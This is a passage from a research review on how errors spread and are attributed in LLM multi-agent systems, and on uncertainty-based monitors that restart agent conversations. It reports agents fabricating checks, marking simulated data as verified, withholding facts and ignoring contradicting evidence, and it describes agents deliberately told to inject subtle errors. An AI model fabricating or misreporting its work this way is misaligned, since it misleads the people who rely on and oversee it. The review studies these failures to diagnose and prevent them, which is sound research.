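Yu and colleagues tested REPA with three Qwen models and six workflows: sequential, hierarchical, parallel voting, debate, a feedback loop and a mesh. They compared it with three simpler methods that estimate the final change from the change at the source and ignore what happens in between.

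| Method | Rank correlation with measured changes | Average absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| One coefficient for everything | 0.04–0.27 | 0.27–0.29 |
| One coefficient per category | 0.09–0.44 | 0.26–0.28 |
| Full table from source to final output | 0.36–0.58 | 0.25–0.26 |
| REPA | 0.83–0.85 | 0.22–0.24 |

The ranges cover the three models. REPA is much better than the simple methods at ranking set-ups from least to most sensitive, so the path an error takes is clearly useful information. But it is only slightly better than the best simple method at predicting the size of a change, and its average error of 0.22 to 0.24 is large for scores between 0 and 1.

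The same pattern appears in ErrPropBench-10, a benchmark that Yu and colleagues built from ten sets of questions on subjects such as DNA, black holes and the Roman Empire. The rank correlation averaged 0.81 and ranged from 0.50 to 0.93. For questions about photosynthesis it was 0.82, but the average absolute error was 0.39, compared with 0.02 for DNA.

The observer's scoring in the prediction test wasn't fully blind, which weakens the test. The observer received a note about the intended error, with an instruction not to treat the note as evidence. A language model may not be able to ignore such a note completely, so the scores may be more regular than they should be.

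Yu and colleagues also used changes in agents' behaviour to find a broken agent. In new runs they disabled the first agent, which made the agents after it behave differently too. Picking the agent whose behaviour had changed most was right 43% of the time. Subtracting the change each agent had probably inherited from earlier ones raised this to 77% and cut false positives from 23% to 5%.

In a separate test, a repair method could restore the original instructions of only one agent. When REPA chose the agent, accuracy rose from about 17% to 31%, close to the intact system's 32%. This kind of diagnosis needs an intact run of the same question for comparison, so it suits testing before deployment better than monitoring a live system.

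### Errors in shared material and errors at one agent

Yu and colleagues put factual errors into HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia passages. When all the agents that read the shared input received the same false information, accuracy fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on average over the six workflows, depending on the model. When only one of these agents received it, accuracy fell by about 2 to 4 points. These results don't depend on REPA's formula.

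The likely reason is that agents that share a false source have nothing to check it against. If only one agent gets the wrong date, the others still have the right one and can object or outvote it. A better model doesn't solve the problem. The largest of the three models was the most accurate in every undisturbed workflow, but it still lost 21 to 33 points when the shared source was false.

Yu and colleagues placed the error in what the agent read. The agent could notice the error and still write a correct message, so the loss of 2 to 4 points includes cases in which no false claim reached the channel. An agent that has already adopted a false claim and argues for it would probably do more damage, so the small loss doesn't rule out that one agent can make a system fail.

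The loss is also an average, so even a small loss means that some runs fail because of the error. If 38 of 100 runs succeed without the error and 35 succeed with it, at least three runs that would have succeeded now fail. The true number may be higher, because other runs can succeed by luck and offset additional failures.

In a question-answering workflow, later agents can usually discard a bad message before anyone writes the final answer. In the detective game, an agent can end the task before the others can correct its mistake. One agent can ruin the result in a system like that, or in one where no other agent has the evidence needed to correct it. A single false input usually does little harm when the other agents still have the original material and decide the final answer.

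### An agent that keeps making mistakes

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, studied a harsher case in which one agent makes mistakes throughout the run and the others don't know. They introduced the mistakes in two ways. AutoTransform rewrites an agent's instructions so that it does its usual job but adds hard-to-detect errors. AutoInject leaves the agent unchanged but alters its messages before they reach the others, by default changing a fifth of the lines or sentences in every message.

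One study tested six existing systems with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o on coding, mathematics, translation and judging which of two texts is better. With a faulty agent in the group, performance dropped by 23.7% in linear systems, 10.5% in flat systems and 5.5% in hierarchical systems. Groups without a faulty agent had scored only about 5 points higher than a single agent, so even a hierarchical group could lose most of its advantage.

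Huang and colleagues attribute the hierarchical systems' resilience to the top agent, which sees several versions of the answer from agents that did the same subtask. This explanation is plausible, but it depends on the extra versions as much as on the hierarchy. In one hierarchical system, the faulty agent was one of two debaters in front of a judge, so the judge always had a second answer. In the linear systems, the faulty agent was the programmer, and the tester after it had only the programmer's code to work with. A linear system with two independent programmers might be much more resilient.

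The comparison also includes only two systems of each type, and one linear and one flat system did only the coding task. Faulty agents reduced performance most in coding, by 22.6%, compared with 9.9% in mathematics, 5.4% in judging texts and 4.7% in translation. A small error can do more damage to a program than to a translation, because one wrong line can make the whole program fail. The differences between the three structures may therefore partly reflect the tasks the systems did.

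The more capable model made a more dangerous faulty agent when it was instructed to make subtle mistakes. GPT-3.5 often stopped following these instructions as the conversation grew longer, or corrected its work when the other agents told it to, and performance dropped by 11.4%. GPT-4o followed the same kind of instructions more reliably, and performance dropped by 18.2%. When errors were inserted directly into messages, the drop was slightly smaller with GPT-4o (11.3%) than with GPT-3.5 (12.1%).

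In a few settings the inserted errors improved the result. The largest gain was 12.1%, for GPT-3.5 agents that judged texts through debate. Perhaps an obviously wrong message makes the other agents examine the question more carefully, or breaks up an agreement on the wrong answer. As in the experiments where one agent was told to disagree, the benefit seems to depend on whether the group was already doing well.

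Huang and colleagues also tried two ways to correct faulty agents. The Challenger changes every agent's instructions so that it can dispute messages it receives. The Inspector is an additional agent that reviews and corrects messages. Using both worked best for the two most vulnerable systems, one linear and one flat, and recovered up to 96.4% of the lost performance.

The other systems recovered less. In REPA's terms, an Inspector resembles the careful middle agent that passes on only 0.3 of an error. It can protect a chain well, but it helps less if the final agent also receives messages that bypass the Inspector.

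### A chain that removes errors

In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) report much better-looking results for chains. They planted no errors in their main experiment. They had GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3-70B write about ten subjects in chains of two or three agents, with 250 chains of each length, and split every response into single claims. An automatic score from 0 to 1, which they call the hallucination score, measures how poorly reference facts support these claims.

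In chains of three, the average score fell from 0.42 for the first agent to 0.27 for the last. In chains of two, it fell from 0.41 to 0.35. They also followed what happened to individual claims from one agent to the next:

| What happened to the claim | Share of transitions |
|---|---|
| The next agent corrected it | 35.2% |
| The error remained | 21.3% |
| The error became weaker | 19.4% |
| The next agent deleted the claim | 11.4% |
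| The error became worse | 7.3% |
| The next agent spoiled or needlessly removed a correct claim | 3.8% |
| The claim changed into a different one | 1.6% |

So a bad claim was much more likely to improve than to get worse. But some of the improvement in the hallucination score came from agents removing content, which can improve the score even if some of that content was true. Factual accuracy fell slightly over the chain of three agents, from 78.9% to 76.9%, while a single agent reached 79.2%.

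The published averages imply that GPT-5.3 always came first in the main experiment, DeepSeek-V3 second and Llama third, because GPT-5.3's average score across all its responses equals the average for all first agents, and Llama's equals the average for all third agents. The fall from 0.42 to 0.27 could therefore mean that later agents repair earlier errors, or that Llama makes fewer unsupported claims in any position.

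An additional experiment with all six possible orders helps to separate these explanations. The final score was 0.26 or 0.27 when Llama came last and 0.33 or 0.34 when GPT-5.3 came last, so the choice of model matters. But GPT-5.3 also did better in last place than in first, where it scored 0.42, which suggests that reading the earlier responses helped it. It is unclear whether errors grew in the chains that began with Llama, because Jamshidi and colleagues give only the final scores for these orders.

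### Why the results for chains differ

Huang and colleagues found that linear systems were the most fragile, while Jamshidi and colleagues found that their chains reduced errors. These findings are compatible because the two kinds of chain work differently. In a linear coding system, each agent has its own job, and the tester can't easily replace the programmer. In Jamshidi and colleagues' chains, every agent gets the original question and all earlier responses, then writes its own updated answer. This is closer to three successive attempts at the same task, so each later agent has a chance to correct earlier errors.

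Accidental errors also differ from those in the experiments of Huang and colleagues. A language model that makes a mistake by accident may not defend it, and the next model may happen to get it right. In the experiments, the faulty agent keeps producing new errors until the run ends, so correcting one message doesn't solve the problem.

Part of the disagreement is about what to count. Jamshidi and colleagues define an amplification factor as the last agent's hallucination score divided by the first agent's. They report a value of about 0.64 for chains of three, where anything below 1 means the errors shrank. One could also define amplification as a group's failure rate divided by that of a single agent. The two measures can give opposite results, since a chain may correct errors in its first draft and still fail more often than one agent working alone. *On the Uncertainty of Large Language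 Model-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes earlier findings that single agents match or beat groups on some tasks.

These results don't show that any one workflow structure is safe in general. Yu and colleagues found that a workflow that starts out more accurate isn't necessarily more robust. With false shared input, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy fell from 38% to 8% in a mesh, where agents are densely connected, but only from 34% to 28% in a workflow with feedback. More connections give agents more chances to correct each other, but they also give an error more paths to the final answer.

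A workflow reduces errors when it brings in evidence that doesn't depend on the original mistake. If three agents vote and each is wrong 20% of the time, the majority is wrong about 10% of the time when their errors are independent, but 20% when they all copy the answer from the same message.

In the factory, another planner reading the same form would not help catch the error. A second agent that reads the scan itself could notice the smudge, or could read the digit as an 8, which would force the group to check again. This would help less if both agents ran on the same model and tended to misread the same digits.

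## Where failures begin in recorded runs

Experimenters know where an error starts if they planted it, but when a system fails on its own, someone has to trace the failure back through the log. Much of the research on such failures uses two public collections of logs. MAST classifies failures by type, and Who&When identifies the agent and step responsible for each one.

### How often agents stop too early

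*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) draws on 1,642 logs from seven multi-agent systems that wrote programs, solved mathematics problems or did general assistant tasks. Six experts read 150 logs and wrote down whatever went wrong, without a prepared list. Their notes became the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), which has 14 kinds of failure. OpenAI's o1 model then labelled the full collection. It found 77% of the failures the experts had marked, and the experts agreed with 83% of those it reported.

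Four of the 14 kinds are closely related to premature action:

| Kind of failure | What the agent does | Share of all labels |
|---|---|---|
| Failure to ask for clarification | Goes ahead on unclear or incomplete information | 6.8% |
| Premature termination | Ends the task before the agents have exchanged the necessary information or met the goal | 6.2% |
| Ignored input | Disregards what another agent contributed | 1.9% |
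| Withheld information | Keeps back something that others needed | 0.85% |

One run can have several labels, and the figures for all 14 kinds of failure add up to 100%, so they are shares of the labels rather than of the runs. Wang and colleagues applied the same taxonomy to 95 failed runs and found an average of 2.9 kinds of failure in each. Premature termination made up only about 8% of their labels but occurred in 22 runs (23%). Failure to ask for clarification occurred in 12 (13%). Premature action is probably common, but most failed runs in these collections went wrong in other ways.

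Agents more often failed to stop in time than stopped too early. In MAST, failure to recognise when to stop accounts for 12.4% of the labels, twice the share of premature termination, and needless repetition of steps accounts for another 15.7%. Which problem is more common depends heavily on the system. Cemri and colleagues ran the same Qwen model 100 times each in ChatDev and MetaGPT, two systems that simulate a software company. With ChatDev, agents ended the task too early in 1 run and failed to recognise when to stop in 94. With MetaGPT, they ended the task too early in 47 runs and failed to recognise when to stop in 3.

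Premature termination in MAST also differs somewhat from premature action. It includes an agent declaring a program finished with half the features missing, even if no other agent held a fact it needed, but excludes an agent that acts prematurely and keeps working, such as one that deletes a file on a hunch.

Withheld information accounts for only a tiny share of the failures in MAST, whereas unshared facts caused most of the wrong answers in the HiddenBench experiments, which divide the facts among the agents on purpose. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that MAST is based on systems whose agents share an orchestrator and a workspace, which leaves them less to withhold. Annotators can also recognise withholding only if the log shows that the agent had the information. In one such log, an agent in charge of a phone app reads that the username must be a phone number.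 It doesn't tell its supervisor, who had supplied an email address, and the login keeps failing.

Cemri and colleagues suggest that agents withholding information is especially likely to ruin a run, because they found it in failed runs of ChatDev and MetaGPT but not in successful ones. The published percentages fit groups of only 10 to 20 runs, so this comparison probably rests on one failed run per system.

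Cemri and colleagues also tried to stop one kind of early ending in ChatDev, where the agent playing the chief product officer sometimes closed a discussion with the chief executive before they had covered all the requirements. They rewrote the instructions so that only the superior agent could end a conversation, and success rose from 25.0% to 34.4% of 32 programming tasks. That is three more tasks, and the new instructions also told the reviewing agents to check unusual cases, so it is unclear how much the change in authority helped.

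### Deciding which mistake was decisive

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) presents Who&When, a dataset of 184 failed runs on questions that require web research, calculation or work with files. Magentic-One, a hand-designed system, produced 58 of the runs. In the other 126, a program called CaptainAgent assembled a team of agents for each question.

Zhang and colleagues define the responsible step by asking what would have happened without the mistake. Let *τ* be the recorded run and *τ*′ the same run with agent *i*'s action at step *t* corrected, and let *Z* be 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. The mistake is decisive if

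*Z*(*τ*) = 1  and  *Z*(*τ*′) = 0

If several mistakes meet this condition, the earliest one counts.

Three experts read the logs and judged what would have happened if the mistake had been corrected, but nobody reran the systems to check. The review took the experts 84 hours in total, or about 27 minutes per run. Each was unsure about 15% to 30% of their own labels, and the three discussed these cases until they agreed.

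The definition leaves room for disagreement. It assumes that the agents' later actions adjust to be correct, which, read literally, makes almost any early mistake decisive. In practice, the experts looked for the most serious mistake, and Zhang and colleagues admit that seriousness can be subjective.

People who labelled later collections also had trouble agreeing. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), three annotators' first independent labels had an agreement score of 0.72 for the agent responsible and 0.64 for the step, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. In *Repair or Resample?* (2026), three people labelled 536 failures separately, then a fourth reviewed their work and decided the final labels. The final label matched all three original ones in 35% of cases and none of them in 19%. This test was strict because a match required the same set of error categories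 as well as the same location. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) does not attribute a failure to a single source, and it allows for annotators who reasonably blame different steps.

### Where errors enter

Wang and colleagues looked for the origin of each failure in 95 failed runs from six systems. They define the origin as the earliest fault whose consequences reach the final result. Who&When supplied 29 runs of Magentic-One and 59 of CaptainAgent's teams, and the MAST collection supplied the other seven. Claude, Anthropic's model, read each log in full and filled in a 38-field record. It had to cite a step or line in the log for each claim about when something happened.

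In the Who&When runs, the median failure originated 18% of the way through, which would be step 9 in a run of 50 steps. The median distance from origin to visible failure was 67% of the run, so there was usually plenty of time to catch the error.

| Origin of the failure | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decision despite adequate information | 40 | 42% |
| Fabrication | 25 | 26% |
| Misread or overlooked observation | 10 | 11% |
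| Coordination between agents | 8 | 8% |
| Interface to a tool | 7 | 7% |
| Defective task description | 4 | 4% |
| External system | 1 | 1% |

In the 40 runs that make up the largest group, the agent had adequate information and still chose badly, so making agents wait for more facts would not be enough to prevent these failures. Fabrication is closer to premature action. An agent claims to have looked up or checked something when it hasn't, or it calls a tool with a placeholder such as "YOUR_GOOGLE_MAPS_API_KEY" instead of a real key. The equivalent in the detective game would be announcing the culprit's hat colour before receiving that fact.

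Coordination faults were less common, but in 10 runs, all with CaptainAgent, the manager gave its team a garbled or substituted task, so the agents never saw the real question. The table shows only eight coordination faults because some of these ten were annotated as other kinds of fault. Fabrication also started a larger share of the failures in CaptainAgent's teams (39%) than in Magentic-One (7%).

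A MAST label alone doesn't identify where a failure began. In the 22 runs with premature termination, the failures began in eleven different combinations of work phase and system component. Wrong decisions were the most common cause, followed by faulty interfaces and fabrications. An instruction to wait longer would help with only some of these failures.

### Evidence that agents didn't use

In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), the log contained evidence contradicting the error before the run failed. In 32 of these, the evidence was already there when the error first appeared. Agents acted on the evidence in 7 runs. In 60 of the 68 runs (88%), an agent had the evidence in its input and didn't act on it. No agent mentioned it in 41 of those runs, and in the other 19 an agent acknowledged it and carried on. For example, one agent assigned to verify the distances to some gyms noted that the distances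 were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

These figures come only from failed runs, so they don't measure how often agents ignore evidence in general. If an agent notices a contradiction, fixes the error and completes the task, the run isn't counted. Successful runs may also contain harmless contradictions. A monitor that raised an alarm at every contradiction could therefore produce many false alarms, and estimating how many would require data from successful runs.

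A problem was flagged in 29 runs (31%). The agent that made the error or its orchestrator flagged it in 17, a tool or verifier in 9, and another agent in only 3. In another 14 runs, an agent expressed uncertainty without flagging a problem, and no one followed up.

Agents responded to trouble in 34 runs, usually by retrying or making a new plan. No response fully removed the error, and only four removed part of it. Typically, the new plan changed the next action but was still based on the mistaken belief, so the agents repeated the same loop in a slightly different form.

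The records show no successful responses largely because each one describes an error that contributed to the final failure, which excludes any error the agents fully repaired. How the responses failed is more informative. An agent that changes its next search while still believing the wrong date is likely to search for the wrong thing again.

Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's own state to just before the error would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56 runs, the fault lay in the plan, the task description or the rule for stopping, so a restored agent would have repeated it. In the remaining four, the error had already reached shared state. The runs offer almost no evidence about effects that a restore cannot undo, because the agents hardly ever changed anything outside their own system.

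A restore also needs a trigger. Wang and colleagues estimated that an independent judge reading the unused evidence could have seen and reached the error in 70 runs. In 20 runs, they thought the most direct remedy would have been to record where each stored fact came from. But they never reran the agents with any of these measures, so the figures are informed guesses about what might have helped.

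### How far to trust the annotation

The main weakness is that a language model, Claude, did all the annotation. Wang and colleagues report no agreement figures for human annotators, and Claude rated its own confidence as high in only 38 of the 95 records. Claude may also miss the same errors as the agents whose logs it read. The runs are the first batches that fitted the budget, not a random sample, though their lengths resemble those in the full Who&When collection.

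Wang and colleagues compared the step Claude chose as the origin of each failure with the human label in the 88 Who&When runs. The two were the same in 40 runs and at most one step apart in 52 (59%). Claude chose an earlier step than the human label in 37 runs and a later one in 11. Many of these logs are short, so near matches can easily happen by chance. In a nine-step log, two steps picked at random are at most one step apart 31% of the time.

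The human labels are also not directly comparable with Claude's answers, because they mark the mistake that made the run fail rather than where the error began. Suppose an orchestrator writes a wrong date into its plan at step 2, and the web surfer searches for that date at step 5. The error began at step 2, but an expert looking for the mistake that made the run fail might choose step 5. Claude could therefore be right and still disagree with the human label, and agreement gives only limited support to its account of what went wrong.

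### The runs that a content filter ended

Wang and colleagues noticed that many of the Magentic-One runs ended after the model provider's content filter rejected the orchestrator's regular progress report to the model. The rejection crashed the orchestrator, and the experiment's own software then printed a "final answer" that no agent had given.

A text search of all 184 raw logs, which didn't rely on Claude's judgement, found this crash in 26 of the 58 Magentic-One runs (45%) and in none of CaptainAgent's. In 25 of the 26, the software supplied a final answer. Human annotators blamed the orchestrator for 4 of these 25 failures and another agent, mostly the web surfer, for the other 21.

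Nobody can tell from the log alone whether the labels are correct. By Zhang and colleagues' definition, a mistake is decisive only if correcting it would have saved the run. The web surfer may have made a serious mistake long before the crash, but the filter might have stopped the run even if that mistake had been corrected. Without the crash, the agents might also have noticed the mistake and recovered.

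Such a run can also look like premature termination even though no agent chose to stop. To address this kind of problem, *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) first separates genuine agent failures from scoring errors, broken tasks and cases in which the surrounding software blocked completion. It then examines what the agent did wrong.

### Automatic blame

Because a person needs about half an hour per log, Zhang and colleagues tested whether a language model could assign the blame. They gave GPT-4o either the whole log at once or one step at a time, asking after each step whether a mistake had occurred. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026), newer models assign the blame when simply asked to. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and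 colleagues, 2026) keeps GPT-4o but gives it a more elaborate procedure, EMFA.

| Model and method | CaptainAgent: right agent | CaptainAgent: right step | Magentic-One: right agent | Magentic-One: right step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 29% | 19% | 12% | 4% |
| GPT-4o, whole log (2025) | 51% | 14% | 53% | 4% |
| GPT-4o, step by step (2025) | 26% | 15% | 33% | 9% |
| GPT-4o with EMFA (2026) | 67% | 50% | 74% | 33% |
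| GPT-5.6 Terra (2026) | 65% | 52% | 68% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (2026) | 62% | 46% | 79% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 5 (2026) | 67% | 51% | 82% | 36% |

The GPT-4o figures come from tests in which the model wasn't given the correct answer to the original question. In 2025, GPT-4o was often no better than chance at finding the step where a failure began. The best methods now find it in about half of the short CaptainAgent logs and a little over a third of the longer Magentic-One logs. Small differences between the newest models mean little, because Zheng and colleagues' percentages are consistent with a test of only 28 Magentic-One runs, in which Opus 4.8 found the right step in 11 and Opus 5 in 10.

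EMFA starts at the step where the failure becomes visible and traces back to the earlier messages that supplied the information. It then works forward, marking where an error entered, where agents passed it on and where it was corrected. A separate search looks for loops in which agents keep trying without progress. The two searches yield at most four candidate steps, and the model judges which one, if corrected, would have made the run succeed. EMFA found the right step in 50% of the CaptainAgent runs, compared with 29% when Liao and colleagues had the model pick the candidates without these searches.

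EMFA did worse with newer open-weight models. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, for example, it found the step in 40% of the CaptainAgent runs and 25% of the Magentic-One runs. Its detailed rules about which agent to blame may suit GPT-4o, or this benchmark, better than other models or benchmarks.

Models may also hold useful information that doesn't appear in their answers. Zheng and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of small models while the models read the logs. With a Qwen model of 7 billion parameters, the classifier found the right step in 48% of the CaptainAgent runs, compared with at most 14% when the researchers asked the model directly. They conclude that the model had information its answers left out. But the classifier learned from labelled runs in the same collection, so it may have partly picked up where in a log the labels tend to fall.

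Higher scores on Who&When show better agreement with its labels, which are uncertain. A method that attributed a crashed run to the content filter would be marked wrong, even if its diagnosis was more accurate than the annotators'. All of these methods are also applied to runs already known to have failed, whereas a monitor watching a live run has to determine whether there is any error to look for.

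## Predicting failure from an agent's uncertainty and restarting the conversation

A detective who can't decide between suspects 4 and 11 is more likely to make the group fail than one whose facts fit only suspect 4. Barbi and colleagues built a monitor on this idea. Whenever an agent is about to act, the monitor estimates the group's chance of success, based on how uncertain the agent was when it wrote down a suspect's number and how many turns have passed. If the estimate falls below a threshold *τ*, the monitor restarts the conversation before the action takes effect.

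### Where the monitor looks for doubt

A language model writes text one token at a time, assigning a probability to every token that could come next. Suppose an agent has written "The culprit is suspect", and the model gives 50% to "4", 30% to "11" and 20% to "17". The finished message doesn't show how close the choice was, but software with access to the probabilities can measure it.

Most tokens in a message have nothing to do with the decision, so Barbi and colleagues measure uncertainty only where the agent writes a suspect's number or, in the fishing game GovSim, an amount of fish. They include the reasoning that the agent writes before it acts. Including the reasoning makes sense because an agent that has just argued for suspect 4 will probably copy the "4" into its action with near certainty, even if it was uncertain when it first wrote the number. For each measure of uncertainty,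 the monitor keeps only the highest value from the whole turn, so a single uncertain mention can raise an alarm. Commercial models may not provide the full list of probabilities, so the monitor uses the ten most likely tokens at each position.

This choice of positions has limitations. When Intel answers a question with yes or no, the answer contains no suspect's number, so the monitor doesn't measure how sure Intel was. The model can also be uncertain which number to write for harmless reasons. An agent that has ruled out suspects 2 and 9 might mention either one first, so the model splits its probability between "2" and "9" without any doubt about the facts.

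### Entropy, varentropy and kurtosis

If a token has probability *p*, its surprise is −ln *p*. This is close to zero for a token the model strongly expected and large for an unlikely one. The monitor uses three summaries of the surprise across the possible tokens:

*H* = −Σ *p* ln *p*

*V* = Σ *p* (−ln *p* − *H*)²

*K* = Σ *p* (−ln *p* − *H*)⁴ / *V*²

Entropy, *H*, is the average surprise. Varentropy, *V*, is the variance of the surprise. Kurtosis, *K*, is high when most of that variance comes from rare, extreme values. (The formula that Barbi and colleagues print for varentropy has an extra minus sign in front of the sum. It must be a slip, since a variance can't be negative.)

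| Probabilities of three suspects | Entropy | Varentropy | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 1.03 | 0.13 | 1.7 |
| 0.97, 0.02, 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 32 |

In the first row, the three surprises are 0.69, 1.20 and 1.61. Their average, weighted by probability, is the entropy, 1.03 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). None of them is far from the average, so the varentropy is low. In the second row, the agent has nearly settled on one suspect, so the entropy is only 0.15. But the two unlikely suspects have surprises of 3.9 and 4.6, far above the average, which raises the varentropy to 0.50.

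Entropy is a more straightforward measure of doubt than varentropy, which is zero both when the model is certain and when it is split evenly between any number of suspects. With two suspects, varentropy peaks when one has about 92% of the probability and the other 8%. High varentropy therefore means that the model favours one suspect but still gives the others some probability.

### From measurements to an alarm

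The monitor learns from finished games. For each turn of a training game, it receives the highest entropy, varentropy and kurtosis, the turn number, and whether the group eventually won. Every turn of a lost game counts as an example of failure, including the turns before anything went wrong. The monitor therefore learns what tends to come before a loss. It has no labels identifying which statements were false.

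Barbi and colleagues scale these inputs to lie between −1 and 1 and fit a ridge regression, the same penalized form of least squares that REPA uses. They let the formula include powers and products of the inputs, up to the fifth degree, because the chance of success may not fall in a straight line as uncertainty rises. The turn number is always an input. Combining it with every possible selection of the three measures, at each degree from one to five, gives 35 candidate formulas for each agent.

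They then choose a formula and a threshold on a separate set of validation games. A candidate does well if it raises at least one alarm in a lost game. It does badly if it raises none in a lost game, or any in a game that the agents won.

For example, suppose the fitted formula were

predicted success = 0.75 − 0.2 × (highest entropy) − 0.01 × (turn number)

with a threshold of 0.5. (These numbers are invented.) On turn 5, an agent with an entropy of 0.15 would get a prediction of 0.67, and the game would continue. An agent with an entropy of 1.03 would get 0.49, and the game would restart. On turn 24, however, even the first agent would get only 0.48. The monitor would restart the game although the agent had hardly any doubt, simply because so much time had passed.

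The formulas that performed best in validation in the asymmetric game have little in common. For Accuser, the best monitor with GPT-4o used entropy up to the third degree. With Llama, it used varentropy and kurtosis up to the fifth degree, which makes 56 terms with the turn number and the constant. With Qwen, it used a linear formula with varentropy and the turn number. The Qwen formula can't distinguish an even split between two suspects from complete certainty, at least where the agent mentions only one number, because both have a varentropy of zero. No single measure seems to be a reliable sign of trouble in every model.

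### Games, models and data

Barbi and colleagues tested the monitor in both versions of the detective game and in GovSim. In the asymmetric version, Accuser and Intel each have their own monitor, and each monitor can restart the game up to the limit, so a game limited to "one reset" can restart twice.

| | Asymmetric game | Symmetric game | GovSim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 10 suspects | 20 suspects | 100 tons of fish, or 210 to 300 |
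| Time limit | 31 turns | 20 turns | 12 rounds |
| Training, validation and test games | 210, 90, 180 | 210, 90, 180 | 26, 14, 20 |
| Models | Llama-3.1-70B, Qwen-2.5-72B, GPT-4o | the same | Qwen-1.5-110B, GPT-4o |
| What a reset restarts | the whole game | the whole game | the last discussion |

Each test set contains only games that were not used to train the monitor. To reduce noise, the researchers ran the 180 detective games four times with Llama and Qwen and three times with GPT-4o.

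Their main comparison is with uninterrupted games. They also compare the monitor with random resets, where an alarm goes off with a fixed probability on each turn. They tuned this probability on the validation games, which makes it a reasonably strong baseline. This second comparison is needed to tell whether the monitor chose good moments to restart or agents just benefit from another attempt.

### How much the resets helped

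With one reset, the success rate in the asymmetric game rose by 10.6 percentage points for Llama, 10.3 for Qwen and 6.1 for GPT-4o. The gains in the symmetric game were smaller, at 7.0, 4.5 and 4.1 points.

The largest gain in the detective game was 17.4 points, for Llama in an asymmetric game with fourteen suspects and two resets. The gains with six and ten suspects were nearly as large, at 16.5 and 15.4 points. All of these games used a monitor trained on games with ten suspects, so the monitor worked despite at least a moderate change in difficulty.

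A second reset helped Llama and Qwen in the asymmetric game but brought no further benefit in the symmetric one. Barbi and colleagues suspect that the symmetric game's rigid messages leave less room for miscommunication. For GPT-4o with two resets in the asymmetric game, the published success rates are higher than the precision, which is impossible because precision divides the same number of correct accusations by an equal or smaller number of games. The reported average gain of 11.8 points for two resets includes these figures, so it is uncertain.

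The version of the paper that Barbi and colleagues presented at a computational linguistics workshop in July 2025 adds a test on code generation, where the largest gain was 2.5 points. Writing code is much closer to what people use agents for than finding a culprit, so gains in ordinary work will probably be smaller than those in the games.

The researchers studied Qwen's asymmetric games in more detail:

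| Procedure | Success rate | Average number of turns |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 59.8% | 23.9 |
| Random resets | 62.5% | 34.3 |
| Worst monitor | 62.0% | 30.6 |
| Second-best monitor | 69.3% | 34.0 |
| Best monitor, one reset | 70.1% | 31.7 |
| Best monitor, two resets | 72.2% | 42.5 |
| Best monitor, resetting only the flagged agent's step | 56.6% | 20.1 |

The standard errors of the success rates are just under 2 points. The best monitor clearly beat random resets while using slightly fewer turns. More playing time alone can't explain its advantage, so the timing of its resets must have mattered. The monitor that did worst on the validation games did no better than random resets in the test, so the validation results were informative about test performance.

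When only the flagged agent's step is reset, the agent chooses its action again but the channel stays the same. The success rate fell by 3.2 points, which could be chance, and there was no sign of a benefit. An agent confused by a false message will read the same message again on its second try. The games also became shorter, so some agents may have replaced a hesitant question with an accusation.

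Even the best monitor achieved less than half of the possible improvement. If a perfect monitor restarted only the losing games, once each, and a fresh attempt had the usual 60% chance of success, the success rate would rise from 60% to 60% + 40% × 60% = 84%. The real maximum is probably somewhat lower, because games with very similar suspects may fail repeatedly. A restart improves the chance of success only if a fresh game is more likely to succeed than the current one.

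### Wrong accusations and games that ran out of time

Dividing the success rate by precision gives the share of games that ended in an accusation, and so separates wrong accusations from games that ran out of turns. For Qwen without intervention, this share is about 77% (60% / 78%), so the agents ran out of turns in the other 23% of games.

The same calculation for each published run of the asymmetric game gives the following averages:

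| Model and procedure | Right accusation | Wrong accusation | Out of turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, no intervention | 60% | 17% | 23% |
| Qwen, random resets | 63% | 18% | 19% |
| Qwen, one reset | 70% | 16% | 14% |
| Qwen, two resets | 72% | 21% | 6% |
| Llama, no intervention | 54% | 18% | 28% |
| Llama, random resets | 55% | 20% | 25% |
| Llama, one reset | 64% | 20% | 15% |
| Llama, two resets | 69% | 21% | 10% |
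| GPT-4o, no intervention | 62% | 38% | 0% |
| GPT-4o, random resets | 63% | 37% | 0% |
| GPT-4o, one reset | 68% | 31% | 1% |

More than half of the failures with Qwen and Llama were games that ran out of turns. With one reset, nearly all of their net improvement came from these games. Wrong accusations hardly changed, and with two resets Qwen's agents made more of them than before. So for the open models, the resets mostly rescued groups that were stuck, which is useful but close to the opposite of stopping an agent that acts too soon.

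Restarting a game also resets its turn count. Qwen's games with two resets lasted 42.5 turns on average, so the 31-turn limit must apply to each attempt separately. A group that has reached turn 25 without a good suspect therefore gains a lot from restarting, whether or not any agent is uncertain.

The monitor always receives the turn number, so it might be predicting failure partly from how long a game has lasted. Comparing it with random resets doesn't rule this out, because random resets also interrupt games that are going well. A better comparison would be a monitor that uses only the turn number, or a rule such as "restart any game that reaches turn 20". If either did as well as the full monitor, the token probabilities would be unnecessary for the stuck games.

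The GPT-4o results are better evidence that uncertainty is useful. Its agents almost never ran out of turns, so resets could hardly have helped by saving games that were about to expire. One monitored reset cut wrong accusations from 38% of games to 31%, while random resets had almost no effect. The monitor's advantage over random resets was about 6 percentage points, or roughly two standard errors if all the games are treated as independent, which is reasonable but not overwhelming evidence.

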